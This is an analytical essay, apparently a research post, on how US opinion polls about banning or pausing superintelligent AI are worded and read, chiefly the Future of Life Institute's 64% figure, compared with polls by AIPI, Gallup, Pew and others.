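Mowshowitz quoted the Statement on Superintelligence in full and then wrote that FLI's polling showed "64% agreement on this". Nolan reported that the public "generally agreed" with the call for a moratorium. But nothing in the slides indicates that respondents saw the statement, and the answers that make up the 64% differ from it in several ways.

The statement calls for a prohibition, while the poll asked whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI. A person can think companies should hold back without wanting the government to force them to. Bryson Gillette seems to recognize the difference. It describes people who are not bought in as "more likely to believe Superhuman AI should be prohibited", which would be an odd description if everyone in the group believed that by definition.

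The statement's first condition is broad scientific consensus, but the answer in the slides mentions only confirmation, not who should give it. Many respondents could reasonably be interpreted as meaning "scientific agreement", the Future of Life Institute's phrase, since respondents preferred international scientific organizations as decision-makers. Low scorers ranked the technology companies first, and some of them might accept a company's own assurance.

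The statement's second condition is strong public buy-in. The poll measures whether buy-in exists, but the slides show no question about whether development should depend on it. Some people may want scientists or regulators to decide without waiting for public opinion.

The best reply is that all of the 64% agree with the statement about what should happen now, even if they disagree about what should happen later. Mowshowitz reads the statement as opposing building superintelligence under "anything like present conditions", and both groups within the 64% share that view. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it in Hardin's press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. If Russell is right, the 34% who want confirmation first are closest to the statement's position, and the 30%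 who chose "never" want something much stricter.

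## What surveys with other wordings found

Respondents to the October survey did not see the Statement on Superintelligence, but in February 2026 the Future of Life Institute put the statement's demand to 1,004 likely voters almost word for word. It asked whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly accept that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports it. Sixty-nine percent agreed (45% strongly and 24% somewhat), 9% disagreed, and 24% were not sure.

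This result is better evidence of agreement with the statement than the 64% from October, though questions earlier in the same survey encouraged agreement. Voters had just chosen one statement from each of six pairs, which set human control, accountability or shared benefits against fast development with light rules. In each pair, between 69% and 80% chose the cautious statement. The question about superintelligence came next, under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", and nothing before it explained what superintelligence is.

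However, voters agreed less with the prohibition than with the four other principles under the same heading. Those principles, such as a requirement that operators can promptly shut down powerful AI, won 76% to 85% agreement. The prohibition also drew the most "not sure" answers. Some people probably did not know the word "superintelligence", and others may have balked at a ban.

### One proposal at a time

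Three other polls asked people to rate a single proposal of this kind. In one, reported in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and conducted about two months before FLI's October poll, 67% of adults favored pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place. In another, conducted by AIPI in June 2026, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them".

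The last poll was about the strictest proposal. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm.

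| Poll | Date and sample | Proposal | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Pause AI that outperforms humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| Future of Life Institute | February 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 9% | 24% |
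| AIPI | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until rules exist | 68% | 25% | about 7% (by subtraction) |

AIPI's proposal probably did best because rejecting it meant accepting that companies may build something they can't show they control. The question also didn't mention a law, ban or pause.

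Support in the other three polls is nearly identical, although the proposals range from a temporary pause to a permanent ban. In FLI's October survey, only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, less than half the share who backed the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill combines a pause with a ban, so people who wanted only the pause could not support it separately. Many respondents may also react more to the general idea of restraining powerful AI than to the terms. If so, these questions measure the direction of opinion well but can't show which policy people want.

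Verasight's question began with "Some experts have proposed" and did not mention experts who disagree. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a more balanced questionnaire about AI. Respondents read that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable, and then that other experts doubt this.

Polls from 2023 suggest how much wording can matter. That March, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. YouGov tested three framings of a pause and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, used a more neutral framing and found 51%. The gap of 7 to 10 points is a reasonable guess at how much a sympathetic framing can add, though it may partly reflect differences between the samples. Support exceeded opposition under all four wordings.

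### Earlier surveys on the same subject

In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported on a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults. They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is closer to FLI's expert-level AI than to superhuman AI. Thirty-one percent of respondents supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it.

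In the Sentience Institute's 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 63% of adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In an AIPI survey the same year, 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Both results are close to the 64% in FLI's poll two years later, although neither survey used FLI's long description of superhuman AI. This makes it less likely that the description produced FLI's majority.

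The polling firm Public First also asked about superintelligence, which it defined as AI significantly more intelligent than any human. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported that 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. That is much closer to the 16% in FLI's survey who were "bought in" than to the headline 5%. The report dates from May 2024, 17 months before FLI's, so it can't show how people reacted to the statement or to recent AI systems. Forty-four percent of respondents did not know that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence, so many of them were forming an opinion on the spot.

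### Questions that mention a cost

Unlike the questions about single proposals, a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on US technological competition, asked people to choose between rules for AI and faster development. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

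A similar question produced a much smaller majority. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll of 2,000 adults by Bullfinch Group. Fifty-four percent chose more government oversight even if progress is slower, 23% chose faster progress even with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. Demand Progress, which sponsored the poll, is an advocacy group that favors AI regulation. Its *Instead of Listening to Americans* describes its campaign against a plan to block state AI laws for a decade.

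Wording may explain much of the 26-point difference. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, which implies that they already exist, so respondents who chose speed had to give up a protection. Bullfinch asked about *more* oversight, which requires a change. Gallup's question also included data security, which people can value without having a view on advanced AI. FLI's claim that the public wants "robust regulation" holds under either wording, but the size of the majority differs between the two polls.

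"More slowly" is still a vague drawback. Two other polls mentioned the drawback US politicians raise most often, losing ground to China, and got opposite results.

| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage potential risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
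| Public First, May 2024, adults | Develop AI responsibly, even if this lets countries like China take the lead | Stay at the technological frontier with the world's most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |

*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported the Fox News result. Both questions mention China, but only Public First's required people who chose caution to accept a Chinese lead. In the Fox News version, a voter could choose careful development and still assume that the US would stay ahead. The polls also differ in date and sample, and opinion of AI has worsened since 2024, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap of about 45 points.

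In Gallup's survey, 79% of respondents said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted safety rules that might slow development. At least 59% must therefore have held both views (79 + 80 − 100). People can hold both when they aren't asked to choose between them.

Respondents to FLI's question on superhuman AI apparently did not have to choose between avoiding superintelligence and keeping the US lead over China. A version that explicitly mentioned a Chinese lead would probably lower the 64%, but it is hard to guess by how much. Some people who would never give up the lead in ordinary AI might do so to avoid superintelligence. Others see superintelligence as the race it matters most for the US not to lose.

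### AIPI's forced choices

AIPI's June 2026 poll provides the best evidence on how the available options affect support for a ban. The pollster described three policies and had the same voters choose between them two at a time:

- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users.
- **Guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control.
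- **A ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proves that they would be safe.

| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |

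Respondents preferred guardrails to both a ban and no regulation, and they preferred a ban to no regulation. The ban is identical in the middle and bottom rows, but the middle row alone would suggest that Americans favor halting AI development by more than three to one, and the bottom row alone that they oppose a halt by about the same ratio.

Since 63% chose the ban in one pairing and 21% in the other, at least 42% of voters, or two-thirds of the ban's supporters, dropped it when guardrails were available. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", and the figures support this reading.

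AIPI found the same pattern with local data centers. Fifty-seven percent of respondents preferred banning them to allowing them without AI-specific rules. When the alternative was allowing them with guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the guardrails.

The wording favors guardrails. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published text of these three questions contains no counterargument. Voters read that guardrails would address bioweapons and loss of control, but nothing about delays or red tape, and no case for leaving companies alone. Where the poll included critics' arguments, 59% supported government safety testing. With more balanced descriptions, guardrails would probably still have come first, but by a smaller margin.

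#### What this means for FLI's question

FLI's published categories include no equivalent of AIPI's guardrails option. The answers that Bryson Gillette classed as "ambiguous" may have included something similar, but only 16% of respondents gave such answers. Someone who wanted companies to go ahead under strict, mandatory rules might well have picked "only after confirmation" as the closest option.

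The 64% may therefore resemble AIPI's 63% in combining people who want a ban with people who want strong rules but were not offered that option. This applies most to the 34% who chose confirmation, since the 30% who chose "never" rejected a softer option. The same reasoning applies to FLI's "immediate pause", which 64% supported when they rated it on its own. The pause is very close to AIPI's ban, since both would stop development until someone proves the technology safe.

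The 21% figure doesn't measure support for what the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, because AIPI asked about a broader ban. AIPI's ban covers every system more powerful than those that existed in June 2026, so it would stop the next version of an ordinary chatbot or a better tool for reading medical scans. A ban on superintelligence would allow both. A broad ban was also unpopular in Public First's poll. According to Dupont and colleagues, 22% of Americans wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, while 35% called it a bad idea.

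AIPI's respondents seem to have distinguished between AI in general and smarter-than-human AI. Sixty-six percent chose guardrails over the broad ban, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control. At least 48% must have given both answers (66 + 82 − 100), so about half of likely voters would let AI keep improving under rules but hold back the systems that worry FLI. The 82% may be inflated, because it comes from an agree/disagree question and people tend to agree with the statements they are shown.

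The guardrails might also amount to a ban on superintelligence in practice, because they require companies to prevent AI from evading human control. If nobody can do that for a superintelligent system, a regulator enforcing the rule would have to block it. Voters who picked guardrails may have had something much milder in mind, such as tests before release.

A better test would ask people to choose between prohibiting superintelligence and allowing it under mandatory safety standards, and would state the main drawback of each. No pollster seems to have published such a question. The closest recent result is less specific. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

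### Random samples and the pace of AI

The February and June 2026 polls about superintelligence used online panels, and AIPI says its panels were opt-in. These polls agree with FLI's October survey, but all of them could share the same errors, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears. Surveys that recruit people at random provide an independent check, though they mostly ask about AI in general.

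*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of these surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication. Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

All five surveys found more negative than positive views. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. The negative shares are almost the same, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. The questions differ in other ways, but a middle answer seems to attract mainly people who would otherwise lean positive.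 The answer options may therefore affect small figures for enthusiasm, such as FLI's 5%, more than large figures for worry.

Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. He takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. He is probably right, but the question asked how concerned people were, and someone who has barely thought about the issue could easily answer "somewhat". The 38% who were very concerned are a safer measure of serious worry.

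Opinion about the speed of AI development is also lopsided. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In that survey, 64% said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar result for February, with 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly.

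The match with FLI's 64% is another coincidence, since these questions are about current AI. People can think it is moving too fast because of jobs, schools or fake videos, without having any view on superhuman systems. Still, large majorities in two random samples were uneasy about the pace, and very few people wanted it to be faster. FLI's majority is consistent with those results, so it is unlikely to be due only to who joins online panels.

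The AP-NORC poll also shows that agreement between the parties depends on the question. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties said it was extremely or very important for the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The parties were also close in AIPI's poll, where 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that smarter-than-human AI should be delayed.
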